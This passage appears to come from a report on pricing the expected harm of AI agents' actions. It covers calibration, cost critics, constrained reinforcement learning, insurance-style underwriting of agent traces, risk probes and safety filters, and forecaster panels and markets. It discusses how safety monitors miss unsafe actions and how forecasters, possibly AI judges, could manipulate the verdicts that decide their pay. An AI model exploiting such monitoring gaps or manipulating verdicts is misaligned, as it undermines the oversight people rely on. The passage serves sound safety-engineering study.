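Decisions also change abruptly at a threshold, so small errors in a charge can matter. Some machine learning measures score a set of forecasts by its distance from the nearest calibrated set, but *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) points out that a low score does not guarantee good decisions. Suppose that skipping the backup has an expected harm of 200 in 16 jobs out of 100 and none in the other 84. Charging the average, 32, for every job would be calibrated. A forecaster that charges 31 for the dangerous jobs and 33 for the harmless ones is always within 1 of that charge. But if the agent skips the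 backup whenever the charge is below 32, it skips it in every dangerous job and runs it in every harmless one, so every choice is wrong. The paper also finds that correcting such forecasts afterward cannot match the guarantees of the best methods that aim at decisions from the start.

According to *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025), anyone can act on perfectly calibrated predictions as though they were the best possible ones, even though they need not be. This guarantee covers decisions that do not affect the predicted event, such as carrying an umbrella when rain is likely. Making a backup changes the probability of the loss, so the company needs calibrated forecasts for each action, including in jobs where the agent would choose a different action.

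Checking only the actions the agent takes would give a misleading picture. With the noisy charges described earlier, every job in which the agent skips the backup has a charge below 32 and an expected harm of 200, even if the charges are right on average over all jobs. (An agent that searches for low forecasts makes this worse.)

A company needs forecasts that suit its own decisions, not every possible decision. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) defines a narrower standard, decision calibration, for a stated set of loss functions, each of which describes what is at stake for one kind of user. These users must be able to work out the average loss from their decisions correctly using the forecasts, and none of them should be able to reduce that loss by adopting another's decision rule. For a forecast charge, the set would consist of the gains and losses in the jobs that the company's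 agents do.

### Finding the tolerable error

A designer can work out the tolerable error for a given set of actions as follows.

1. List every action, including doing nothing, with its gain and the best estimate of its expected harm. Find the action with the highest gain minus harm, and calculate its lead over each of the others. In the migration, making the backup leads skipping it by 168 and doing nothing by 68. In the clean-up, working in stages leads the script by 10 and doing nothing by 60.

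2. Use the leads as limits on separate errors. The best action's charge can be too high by anything less than its smallest lead, and a rival's charge can be too low by anything less than the best action's lead over it. If both are wrong, the two errors together must stay below the lead.

3. Find the range for a shared error. For each rival, divide the difference in gains by the difference in charges. A rival with a higher charge than the best action sets a minimum for *k*, and one with a lower charge sets a maximum. The highest minimum and the lowest maximum are the ends of the range.

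4. Convert the limits into probabilities and test them against other estimates of the risk, since the leads in step 1 rest on an estimate that may itself be wrong. The agent skips the backup if its charge is below 32, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 6,250. If the true risk might be 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the exact charge is only 40 and the lead shrinks from 168 to 8. (Checking probabilities this small is a problem in itself.)

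5. Estimate how often the forecaster's errors will cross a limit, and multiply by the lead that the agent would lose. For the migration, reducing the noise from σ = 2 to σ = 1 saves about 25 per job, which is the most the company should pay for the improvement.

6. Repeat the calculation for every kind of job before adjusting the charges. Multiplying all charges by 2.3 would put the migration in the middle of its range, with room for a fifteenfold error in either direction. The same multiplier would raise the charge for cleaning up the database in stages to 230, and the agent would refuse a job worth 60.

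## Forecasting harm with a learned model

A company whose agents have done many similar jobs can train a model on the records to forecast harm. Because the model responds almost at once, the company can use it to price every action an agent considers. The data makes training hard, because most records contain no loss, and a loss that does occur may appear long after the action that caused it.

### From records to a charge

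Each row of the training data should describe one action using only what was known just before the agent took it. For a database migration, that includes the command, the size of the database and whether another copy exists. Later information, such as an error message during the migration, has to be left out because the model won't have it when it sets a charge.

The company then assigns a loss to each row. The forecast question for the migration covers four months, so last week's jobs have no label yet. If the company records their losses as zero, the model will learn that the newest software is safe. People can supply labels sooner by rating actions. For *WebGuard* (2025), annotators assigned one of three risk levels to individual actions on 193 websites, based on the possible consequences. But a rating like this is itself a forecast, and the company still has to assign a loss to each level.

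Next, the company trains one model to estimate the probability of a loss, with the log score as the training penalty, and another to estimate the size of any loss that occurs. Because losses are rare, developers often balance the data by discarding most of the loss-free rows, which inflates the forecasts. If the company keeps every loss and 1 in 100 of the loss-free rows, the odds of a loss in the training data are 100 times the true odds. The model then forecasts a risk of 1 in 1,000 as about 1 in 11, and the charge for skipping the backup rises from 200 to about 18,200. The charge for making the backup rises from 2 to about 200, so the agent does nothing. The company corrects this by dividing the model's odds by 100.

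Other errors will remain, so the company should calibrate the model on jobs kept out of training. One method is isotonic regression, which replaces scores with observed frequencies but never gives a higher-scored action a lower probability. If the calibrated model gives a new migration an 8 in 10,000 chance of a loss averaging 250,000, the expected loss is 200. The charge is that amount minus the expected loss from leaving the old system alone.

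A calibrated model can still misestimate the effect of an action. Suppose engineers have skipped backups mostly on small databases, where only 10,000 was at stake. The average loss per skipped backup is then about 10, and a model that doesn't account for size will charge 10 for skipping the backup on a large database. Recording the size fixes this case. To deal with unrecorded reasons for skipping backups, the company can choose at random which low-stakes jobs get a backup.

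### Cost critics

A job may take dozens of steps, and a loss at the end doesn't show which of them to charge for. Reinforcement learning has a standard tool for this problem, the cost critic, which is a model that estimates the total cost still to come. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it in the same way as an estimate of future reward, with costs in place of rewards:

V_C(s) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

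Here s is the current situation, c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at each step from now on, and γ is a discount factor. Separating the first cost from the rest gives a recursive equation for the expected cost of taking action *a*:

Q_C(s, a) = E[c + γV_C(s′)]

where c is the immediate cost and s′ is the next situation.

In the staged migration, the agent copies the records without a backup and the old server erases itself a week later. After that, the expected loss is 200, or 2 if the agent has made a backup in the meantime. Suppose agents go back to make one in 10 per cent of jobs. With γ set to 1, the expected cost just after copying is

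0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 2 = 180.2

The critic therefore puts a cost on the copying step, although no damage occurs until the server erases itself.

To train the critic, developers adjust its estimate for each step toward the cost of that step plus its estimate for the next one. This helps the critic learn more from rare losses. Once it has learned from past losses that erasing the server without a backup costs 200 on average, every new job that reaches that point improves the estimates for earlier steps, even if that job causes no loss.

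At each step, the company should charge the agent only for the change in the critic's estimate, because charging the full estimate every time would make the agent pay for the same loss repeatedly. The agent then pays 180.2 for copying and another 19.8 if the server erases itself with no backup, for a total of 200. If the agent goes back and makes the backup, it gets 178.2 back, so it pays 2 in all.

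A cost critic can estimate losses months ahead even if the agent plans only one step ahead, but γ must be close enough to 1 that late losses count at nearly their full size. The estimates also depend on what the agent usually does next, so developers have to keep updating the critic as the agent changes. For example, if agents started making the backup in 90 per cent of jobs, the correct estimate after copying would fall to about 22.

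### Finding a price that meets a limit

Cost critics come from constrained reinforcement learning, in which the designer sets a limit on expected cost and the agent earns as much reward as it can within that limit. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, traces the approach to Altman's 1999 work on constrained Markov decision processes. Training replaces the limit with a price, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. The agent's reward becomes r − λc, and after each round of training the price changes by the rule

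λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

C is the average cost in that round, d is the limit and η sets the speed of adjustment. The price rises while costs exceed the limit and falls once they are below it.

A forecast charge fixes the price at 1 per unit of expected harm and lets the amount of harm vary. With a multiplier, the company limits expected harm and lets the price, λ, vary, so the price can end up far from 1. Suppose the limit is 20 per migration. At first the agent skips every backup, expected harm is 200 and λ rises. When λ passes 0.15, the agent switches to making backups, expected harm falls to 2 and λ falls again. λ settles around 0.15, with the agent skipping about 9 per cent of backups, although each skipped backup leaves society worse off by 168. With a limit of 1, λ climbs to 35 and the agent does only half the jobs.

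In 2024, a method called Safe RLHF applied the multiplier to language models. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), people compare pairs of responses, and a cost model learns to give the less safe one a higher cost. The comparisons show which response is worse, but they give neither a probability of harm nor a loss in money, so the model's costs would need calibration before use as charges. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit, so a charge based on it would be zero for all harm below the limit.

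Han shows how much calibration matters. He trained a small model to answer questions about images, with limits of 10 per cent on harmful help and 10 per cent on refusals of legitimate requests. The model that scored its responses ranked them well but overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so even a policy that never refused would have seemed to break the limit. The penalty on refusals kept rising, although the true refusal rate was about 2 per cent, and worked against the limit on harm.

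| Training | Harmful responses to new prompts |
|---|---|
| No limits | 8.9 per cent |
| Limits with the raw scores | 7.6 per cent |
| Limits with calibrated scores | 4.8 per cent |

About 200 labels per question were enough for the calibration, but they would not be enough for migrations, where 200 jobs would probably include no loss. A harm model that ranks actions perfectly can still produce useless charges. Han showed this in another test by distorting a scorer's probabilities without changing their order. Raising them to the power of 0.3, which inflates them, drove both prices to their maximum. Cubing them, which shrinks them, drove the price on harm to zero, and training proceeded as if there were no limit.

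Training methods can also cancel the price. GRPO, a common way to train language models, compares several responses to the same prompt and divides the differences in reward by their spread. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that adding up rewards and penalties before this division makes the penalty multiplier unreliable. Han gives the simplest case. If the reward is 1 − p and the penalty is λp, where p is the probability of harm, the total is 1 − (1 + λ)p. Dividing by the spread removes the factor 1 + λ, so λ has no effect. A forecast charge would still have an effect because it is weighed against a separate gain, and the better action would still rank first. But the division would remove the size of its lead, so in a group of two responses, a lead of 168 would influence training no more than a lead of 10.

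Girgis and colleagues correct the problem by scaling rewards and costs separately, and report better compliance with limits in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same idea to models that turn images and instructions into physical actions. These experiments concern costs that appear within a response or a short run, which are easier to handle than a loss that appears three months later.

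### Predicting danger several steps ahead

Several recent systems for agents that use software tools predict later harm, but they use the prediction to stop an action instead of pricing it. *SafePred* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes old logs, which looks like routine tidying but becomes a problem when an auditor needs them. *JANUS* (2026) predicts a summary of what will happen next, then judges whether it is safe.

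Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, train a small model that keeps a running summary of the agent's session and scores each action before the agent carries it out. The model has to recognize early steps toward danger, such as moving a confidential file into a folder that the agent will later share publicly. Its training label is 1 for a hazardous action. For each of the K steps before the hazard, the label is

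exp(−(n − 1)/ρ)

where n is the number of steps until the hazard and ρ sets how fast the label shrinks. With ρ = 2, the labels for the three preceding steps are 1, 0.61 and 0.37, counting backward. The system stepped in before the first hazardous action in 96.3 per cent of dangerous long sessions.

Those labels would give the wrong charges, because they measure how close a step is to a hazard in sessions that end badly. A step three actions before the damage gets 0.37 whether such steps lead to damage every time or once in a thousand. A cost critic trained on both these sessions and harmless ones would estimate an expected loss by averaging over both outcomes. Lin and colleagues used safe sessions to set their thresholds for stopping an action, which controls false alarms but doesn't turn the scores into probabilities.

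### Trace-economic underwriting

The most complete attempt to price an agent's actions comes from insurance. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) price each session separately, using the customer, the task and the trace (the record of the agent's actions). They score every action on five dimensions. In one of their examples, also a migration, a coding agent overwrites production records without a trial run.

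| Dimension | What it measures | Score for the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | How hard the action is to undo | 0.90 |
| Blast radius | How many files, records or services it affects | 0.85 |
| Uncertainty | How unsure the agent is about what to do | 0.40 |
| Temporal position | Where it comes in the session | 0.80 |
| Attribution | How clearly the records would tie a loss to it | 0.90 |

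For coding tasks, the score of an action is

r = irreversibility × [0.35 × S(blast radius) + 0.25 × uncertainty + 0.15 × position + 0.25 × attribution]

where S is the logistic function, S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The migration scores 0.621. Actions that only read files score zero, because irreversibility multiplies everything else. The risk score for the session, R, is 60 per cent of the average action score plus 40 per cent of an average over the riskiest actions, and the probability of a loss is

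p = S(6R − 3)

In the example, R is 0.290 and p is 22.1 per cent. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

The full formula for an insurance claim also subtracts the deductible, caps the payout, removes the share the customer agreed to bear, and discounts losses that are hard to attribute. A forecast charge should leave out these adjustments because they affect what the insurer pays, not how much harm occurs.

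The premium adds an amount for extreme losses:

Premium = 1.05 × expected loss + 0.3 × CVaR₉₅ + $50

CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases, about $18,327 here. The premium comes to $12,324, nearly twice the expected loss. An insurer needs the extra money to survive a bad year, but the premium is too high for a charge that should equal the expected harm. The gap is wider for rare losses. If the chance of any loss is below 5 per cent, every loss falls within the worst 5 per cent of cases, so CVaR₉₅ is 20 times the expected loss and the premium is just over seven times the expected loss. The agent in the running example would still make its backup at that price, but the agent that removes duplicates would refuse the job, because it can tolerate charges only up to 1.6 times the right level.

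The probabilities depend heavily on choices in the formula. In the example, Xu and colleagues use the riskiest action for the second part of R, but elsewhere they define that part as the average of the riskiest fifth, which would be two of the ten actions. Using that average would lower the probability to 13 per cent and the expected loss to about $3,800. The formula also cannot give a probability below 4.7 per cent, even for a session that only reads files. With 200,000 at stake, every migration would have an expected loss of at least 9,500, with or without a backup. Xu and colleagues say that users should refit the numbers 6 and −3 for each type of work. For rare losses, this would take a great many records.

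The irreversibility scale is also too coarse to price a backup. It assigns 0.70 to a deletion that can be restored and 1.00 to a permanent one. Lowering the migration's irreversibility from 0.90 to 0.70 reduces the probability of a loss from 22 to 16 per cent, but a backup in the running example removes 99 per cent of the risk.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on reversibility alone. Its hand-written rules record which tools can undo the effects of others, and the system blocks any call that it cannot find a good enough way to reverse. This approach needs no loss data, but it improved average task reward in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type. Kang and colleagues note that reward does not directly measure how much harm the system prevented.

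### What the underwriting tests measured

Xu and colleagues first tested their prices on simulated sessions. The average pricing error was $17,700 when every customer paid the same price for a product, and $569 when prices were based on traces. The simulator gave each session a hidden probability of failure, added noise to that probability to generate the action scores, and defined the correct price as the probability times an average loss. The test therefore shows that the method can recover a probability from noisy scores derived from it. Real actions may contain much less information about later harm.

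They also ranked 5,000 real traces of coding agents by risk. They measured the ranking by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. Their model scored 0.637, compared with 0.676 for a neural network trained on sequences of tool calls and 0.548 for the session score R alone. Passing R through the logistic formula can't change how it ranks traces, so it's unclear what raised the score from 0.548 to 0.637. The bad cases were also failed tasks, which are different from losses. An agent can fail to fix a bug without harming anyone, and it can cause a loss while completing its task, for example by losing records during a migration.

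Xu and colleagues wrote the rules that assign dollar losses to real traces, basing the amounts loosely on public incidents. In an audit of 300 traces, a second expert accepted 295 of the suggested labels unchanged. The experts fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in 53.7 per cent of traces and partly endorsed it in the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these results support the labels but not the size of the losses.

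On 1,000 real traces, the same forecasts helped decide when a person should step in. The policy was to intervene whenever the expected loss avoided exceeded the cost of intervening. This cut the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases by 72 per cent, to about $3,100, with interventions in 18.8 per cent of sessions. Intervening in every deletion, database action and financial action affected 25.7 per cent of sessions and left that average at about $5,000. Rules again set the losses and the share of each loss that an intervention would prevent.

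Premiums alone prevented nothing. They changed who paid, because the agents had already acted and never saw a price.

### When high accuracy hides dangerous actions

A harm model can seem accurate because almost all the actions it scores are harmless. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal state, to predict whether the model's next tool call would be low, medium or high risk. For GPT-OSS 20B, the probe was right in 90.3 per cent of 987 test cases, while always answering "low" would have been right in 88.8 per cent.

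| True risk | Predicted low | Predicted medium | Predicted high | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 818 | 40 | 18 | 93 per cent |
| Medium | 16 | 24 | 2 | 57 per cent |
| High | 17 | 3 | 49 | 71 per cent |

Suppose the company charges 0, 20 and 200 for the three levels, and these amounts equal the true expected losses at each level. The charges based on the probe total 15,140 and the true expected losses total 14,640, so an auditor who checked only the totals would be satisfied. But the company would charge nothing for 17 high-risk actions and 200 each for 18 low-risk ones.

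The company could reduce these errors by using the probe's probabilities instead of its top answer. In one step of a financial task, the probe gave 43.8 per cent to low risk, 48.4 per cent to medium and 7.8 per cent to high. The top answer leads to a charge of 20, while the probabilities give

0.484 × 20 + 0.078 × 200 ≈ 25

This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, which accuracy does not show.

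The same weakness appears in other systems. *OSGuard* (2026) reports that one safety filter caught only 21 per cent of all unsafe actions in tests, although 82 per cent of the actions it flagged were unsafe. If the company charged only for flagged actions, it would charge nothing for almost four-fifths of the unsafe ones.

Tatsat and Shater labeled tools by risk using keywords for each tool, classing 920 as low risk, 27 as medium and 21 as high. Running a shell command is always high risk under this scheme, whether or not a backup exists. If an agent uses the same tool for migrations with and without a backup, both get the same label and the same charge, so the charge gives the agent no reason to make the backup, and more data would not fix this.

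A probe that used the model's full internal state, instead of a simplified version, was right 94.0 per cent of the time but still identified only 30 of 51 medium-risk actions. On a benchmark with different tools, the risk probes matched the labels only 44 to 53 per cent of the time, partly because Tatsat and Shater had to guess how those tools fitted their three risk levels. If a company gives its agents new tools, its harm model is therefore likely to misprice actions that use them until the company has collected new labels.

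## Forecasting harm with a panel of people or AI systems

A harm model is unreliable for new tools, but a person or an AI system built on a language model can still estimate a new tool's risk by reading its manual. Two people who read the same manual can disagree by a factor of 100 about a small risk. With a panel of forecasters, the charge depends less on any one member's estimate.

### From the question to the charge

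For the database migration, the organiser sends each panel member the question about the audit on 1 July, along with the agent's plan and a description of both systems. Members answer without seeing one another's numbers, so early answers can't influence later ones. Each member estimates the probability of loss and how many customers it would affect. The organiser converts the answers into money, combines them, subtracts the loss expected if the database were left alone, and charges the agent the difference. After the audit, the organiser scores every member and gives more weight to those with good records, although one audit is very little evidence of how well a member forecasts a rare loss.

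The organiser should multiply each member's probability by that member's loss before combining the forecasts. Suppose one member forecasts a 2 per cent chance of losing 10,000 and another a 0.05 per cent chance of losing 400,000. Both forecasts give an expected loss of 200. Averaging the probabilities and the losses separately, then multiplying the two averages, gives about 2,100.

### Five forecasts and three charges

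Suppose five members agree that a loss would average 200,000 but put its probability at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 2,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 500 and 1 in 50. The organiser could take the mean, the median (the middle forecast) or the average of the log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are

ln(p / (1 − p))

and the organiser turns their average, m, back into a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). For small probabilities, this is almost the same as multiplying the five forecasts together and taking the fifth root.

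| Forecasts | Charge from the mean | Charge from the median | Charge from the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 944 | 200 | 231 |
| Highest is 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 50 | 8,144 | 200 | 380 |
| Lowest is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000 | 940 | 200 | 92 |

All nine charges are high enough to make the agent back up the records in the ordinary job. The method matters more for an urgent job, where skipping the backup might be worth an extra 500. With the original forecasts, only the mean gives a charge high enough to stop the agent from skipping it.

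The best way to combine the forecasts depends on why the members disagree. If exactly one of them understands the new system, and each is equally likely to be that member, the chance of a loss is the mean, about 1 in 212. If they all have the same evidence and their numbers differ only by random multiplicative errors, the mean is too high, and the median or the average of the log-odds will usually be closer. The median is barely affected by a single extreme forecast, even if it comes from the one engineer who has noticed that the new system deletes its source files. Asking members for their reasons, and then letting them revise their numbers, helps the organiser tell these cases apart.

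Some organisers also push the combined forecast away from 50 per cent, which statisticians call extremizing. Peker and Wilkening (2024), in *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs*, note that combined forecasts are often too cautious and that extremizing can improve calibration in many settings, though not all. Extremizing is dangerous when harm is rare, because it pushes a low probability even closer to zero. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 cuts the charge of 231 to 8, and the agent skips the backup. If the organiser instead pushes the forecast away from a known average rate of 1 in 2,000, the same factor raises the charge to about 350.

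### Speed and cost

Human panels are too expensive to use for pricing single actions. If five experts each spend an hour on the migration at 100 an hour, their forecast costs 500, which is five times what the job earns. If the same forecast covers 1,000 similar jobs, it costs 0.50 per job. A human panel can therefore price a class of actions, such as moving a database that has more than 5,000 customers and no second copy, and the company can look up the charge whenever an agent proposes an action in that class.

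AI forecasters are cheap enough to assess each action separately. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Lukas Nel tested five language models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events. Claude Opus 4.5 cost about 4 cents a question and GPT-5.2 about 10 cents. The models received only the question and its description. Systems that search for evidence are slower. If a forecast took five minutes, an agent that needed one at each of 60 steps would spend five hours waiting.

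Costs are also hard to compare across systems. A survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, cites an audit in which none of eight papers on forecasting agents reported the agents' running costs.

A company could use AI forecasts for most actions and ask people only about the doubtful ones, but it would need to know how uncertain each forecast is. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to take another model's forecast and return a range of plausible probabilities. They trained it on outcomes and on how much human forecasts varied. On questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, the width of the range predicted forecast errors better than language models' stated confidence did. For the migration, the company would base the charge on the average of the range. It would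 send the question to people if the range gave charges both above and below 32, the charge at which the agent's choice changes.

### How accurate panels are now

The best AI forecasters clearly trailed expert forecasters in 2025 but came close to them in 2026. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models on 464 questions from the second half of 2024 from the forecasting website Metaculus. Each model received summaries of recent news and answered every question five times. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a Brier score of 0.135. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Experts whom Metaculus paid to answer some of the same questions did significantly better.

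Lu also found that the score depends heavily on the prompt. When the prompt asked for a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the event, o3's score worsened to 0.199. Combining o3's five answers by the mean instead of the median hardly changed its score (0.136 against 0.135). But those answers came from a single model and were to ordinary questions, so the result should hardly reassure an organiser whose choice of method moves a charge from 200 to 944.

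Nel's results look worse. The questions resolved in October and November 2025, and 40 per cent of the answers were yes. A constant forecast of 40 per cent would have scored 0.240. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227, and the other four models scored between 0.339 and 0.433. Nel concludes that those four were worse than uninformed guessing.

A simpler explanation is that some models misread the request. Nel asked each model for a yes-or-no answer and its confidence that the answer was yes. GPT-5.2 stated less than 50 per cent only once in 300 questions, yet its answers were right 65 per cent of the time, so it cannot have answered yes to nearly everything. It was probably stating its confidence in whichever answer it gave, so a confident no was scored as a confident yes. The same mistake would inflate a forecast charge. If a model is 99 per cent sure that a migration is safe and the company reads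 this as a 99 per cent chance of loss, the charge is 198,000. GPT-5.2 was still somewhat overconfident under either reading, since its answers were wrong 28 per cent of the time when it stated more than 90 per cent.

A system that searches the news for evidence had stronger results, though on different questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its system matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the ForecastBench benchmark. The system did worse than the market price on questions from heavily traded prediction markets. But combining its forecasts with the market price beat the price alone, which suggests that the system used information or reasoning that traders had missed.

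The most direct comparison is a recurring Metaculus tournament. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, on a scale where 0 is a tie and negative scores mean the professionals won. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap was far too small to be statistically significant, but this does not prove that the teams are equally good, because results varied a lot from question to question and four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported a similar finding in August 2026 from the Forecasting Research Institute, which could no longer distinguish the performance of AI systems from that of skilled people on ForecastBench. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting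 company.

Choosing good members mattered more than having many. A team of all 274 AI systems in the summer tournament scored −12.08. An older experiment, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, took the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 questions. The median scored 0.20, better than nine of the 12 models, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The largest study of collective forecasts appeared in the journal PNAS in October 2026. Dickerson and colleagues examined about a million resolved questions from Kalshi, Metaculus, Polymarket and Manifold. According to the abstract, as quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), the forecasts were well calibrated overall but systematically too high or too low in some "highly consequential areas".

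### From public questions to an agent's actions

These results are good evidence that panels can weigh public information about elections, prices and sport, but weaker evidence that they can forecast harm from an agent's actions. Michael Gilead, a co-author of the PNAS study, told the Israeli newspaper Globes that 80 per cent of its questions concerned sport and economics, and that forecasts were less accurate for more distant events. *FutureEval spring results* gives example questions, such as the average US petrol price in April 2026. Forecasters can look up last month's petrol price, but the evidence about a migration is in the company's own logs and code, which a panel can see only if the company shares them.

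The questions also resolve sooner, and far more of them resolve yes. Lu's questions took 38 days on average, while the migration question takes four months. A forecaster can do well on questions where 40 per cent of the events happen and still be unable to distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance.

*Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* describes a human panel that forecast disease outcomes, a subject closer to harm. When the researchers grouped forecasts into steps of 5 percentage points, the panel's calibration error, the average squared gap between forecasts and frequencies, was 0.0015. The square root is about 4 percentage points, which is excellent for most purposes. But a 4-point error changes the charge for a possible loss of 200,000 by 8,000. The panel's errors on very small probabilities may have been much smaller, but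 we can't tell from the average.

Forecasts on a given subject can also be consistently biased. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found that political prices on Kalshi and Polymarket were too close to 50 per cent. A panel with the same bias would overstate small risks and make agents too cautious.

Even a well-calibrated source can be badly wrong on one occasion. On the night of Brazil's presidential runoff, a website's live projection gave the winner a 99.8 per cent probability more than an hour before markets reached 90 per cent (Coelho, *Reading the Count*, 2026).

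How AI systems compare with people probably carries over to forecasts of harm better than the scores of either, since both would face the same unfamiliar questions. A company should still test its own panel on outcomes that occur often, such as whether a migration will need a second attempt, before relying on it to forecast losses.

### Consistency checks

The company can test a panel before any outcome is known by asking it related questions and checking that the answers are logically consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten such checks. Three of them apply to the migration as follows, where F is the stated probability.

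| Check | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | The chances of a loss and of no loss add up to 1 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, then F(P) ≤ F(Q) | A loss by 1 June is no more likely than a loss by 1 July |
| Condition | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | The chance that copying fails, times the chance that the records are then unrecoverable, equals the chance of both |

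They measure an inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. If the forecaster states a for an event and b for its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Stating 50 and 60 per cent gives about 0.01, which they use as the limit for passing.

Among the models tested, those with more consistent answers also had better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some consistency checks, including the one on conditional probabilities, but other checks revealed little. A company can use this finding to help choose between forecasters. However, consistency does not show that any particular forecast is right, because someone who believes that all software is ten times safer than it is can still answer every question consistently.

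The usual limit is also too loose for rare harm. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1 per cent probability of a loss but a 99 per cent probability of no loss, which implies a 1 per cent probability of a loss. The first answer implies a charge of 200 and the second a charge of 2,000, yet the guaranteed profit is only about 0.005, so the forecaster is within the limit. A company should compare the charges directly.

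Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers until they agreed with each other. Its answers became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment but not on others, and they were no more accurate. Consistency is therefore more useful for testing forecasters than for training them.

### Paying forecasters without the outcome

Forecasters paid by a scoring rule must wait until the audit in July, and some harms are never audited. Peer prediction instead pays each forecaster based on how their report compares with the others'. This method assumes that the reports are related only because the forecasters have evidence about the same thing.

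Suppose two engineers separately inspect a migration script. Each sees a warning sign in 80 per cent of dangerous scripts and 20 per cent of safe ones, and the company pays them when their reports agree. If half of all scripts are dangerous, an engineer who sees a warning sign can expect a 68 per cent chance that the other sees one too, so reporting it pays best. If only 1 script in 1,000 is dangerous, that chance falls to 20.2 per cent, and the engineer can expect to earn more by reporting no warning sign.

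Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a remedy in 2005. The organiser works out what each engineer's report implies about the other engineer's report, then scores that implied forecast with a proper scoring rule. Honest reporting then earns the most on average, if the organiser knows how the evidence is related and the other engineer is honest. But here, seeing a warning raises the chance that the other engineer sees one only from 20.0 to 20.2 per cent, so reporting it honestly earns just half a cent more on a Brier payment that ranges up to $1,000.

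In a self-resolving market, forecasters report in turn, and the organiser scores earlier reports against a later one instead of the outcome, assuming that the later forecaster is better informed. The company could therefore settle payments the same day. But both methods will pay panel members for agreeing even if they all overlook the same flaw in the backup software. This is a particular danger with AI panels because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

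In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) also criticizes letting forecasters influence the verdict that determines their payment, using the migration of a production system as an example. Their reports should influence the decision, but a forecaster who can also influence the verdict can profit by manipulating it. Suppose payments range over an amount L, and a report can change the probability of a verdict by at most ε from what an independent process would give. The advantage of honesty can then fall by as much as 2Lε. If L is 100 and honesty would otherwise earn 10 more than the best lie, honesty is guaranteed to remain the best policy only when ε is below 5 percentage points. Raising the payments doesn't help, because it increases the reward for manipulation in the same proportion. If an AI judge reads the forecaster's report before reaching a verdict, the report's influence could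 easily exceed this limit.

Della Penna also shows that the incentive to report honestly can vanish as a panel grows. In the model, several people have evidence about a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, and the majority decides the group's verdict. If payments depend only on that verdict and the outcome, one report in a large panel rarely changes anyone's payment. Paying each person for agreeing with the majority of the others avoids this problem. The table shows how much a person gains by reporting honestly when payments span a range of 100 and each person's evidence is right 70 per cent of the time.

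| People with evidence on the question | Payment based on the shared verdict | Payment for agreeing with the others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | at most 26 | 23 |
| 25 | at most 2 | 38 |
| 101 | at most 0.001 | 40 |

This objection does not apply to schemes that score each person's own forecast against the shared verdict. The proposed alternative also relies on both answers being equally likely, so when harm is rare it would lead people to report that everything is safe, like the two engineers.

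Random audits are more promising for a forecast charge. The company commits in advance to settling a share of payments by an independent check, and forecasters can neither predict nor influence which payments are checked. In the example above, if a report can shift the usual verdict by 8 percentage points, auditing more than 37.5 per cent of forecasts restores the incentive to be honest. For the migration, an engineer could try to restore a sample of records from the backup on the day of the move. That would show whether the backup works, but the company would still have to wait until July to learn whether any records were missing.

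## Forecasting harm with conditional prediction markets

A panel can use only what its members know, and the organiser may not think to invite someone with the relevant knowledge. For example, a programmer at the firm that makes the backup software might know that it sometimes leaves out large files. A prediction market gives that programmer a reason to bet on that knowledge, because anyone can take part and whoever corrects a wrong price can expect a profit.

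In April 1996, the economist Robin Hanson first posted the idea of using conditional prediction markets to guide decisions, as he recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026). He calls it futarchy when a government or other organisation uses it to choose policies. To set forecast charges, the company would run one market for each action and convert the prices into charges. Since the charges determine what the agent does, the markets together form a decision market.

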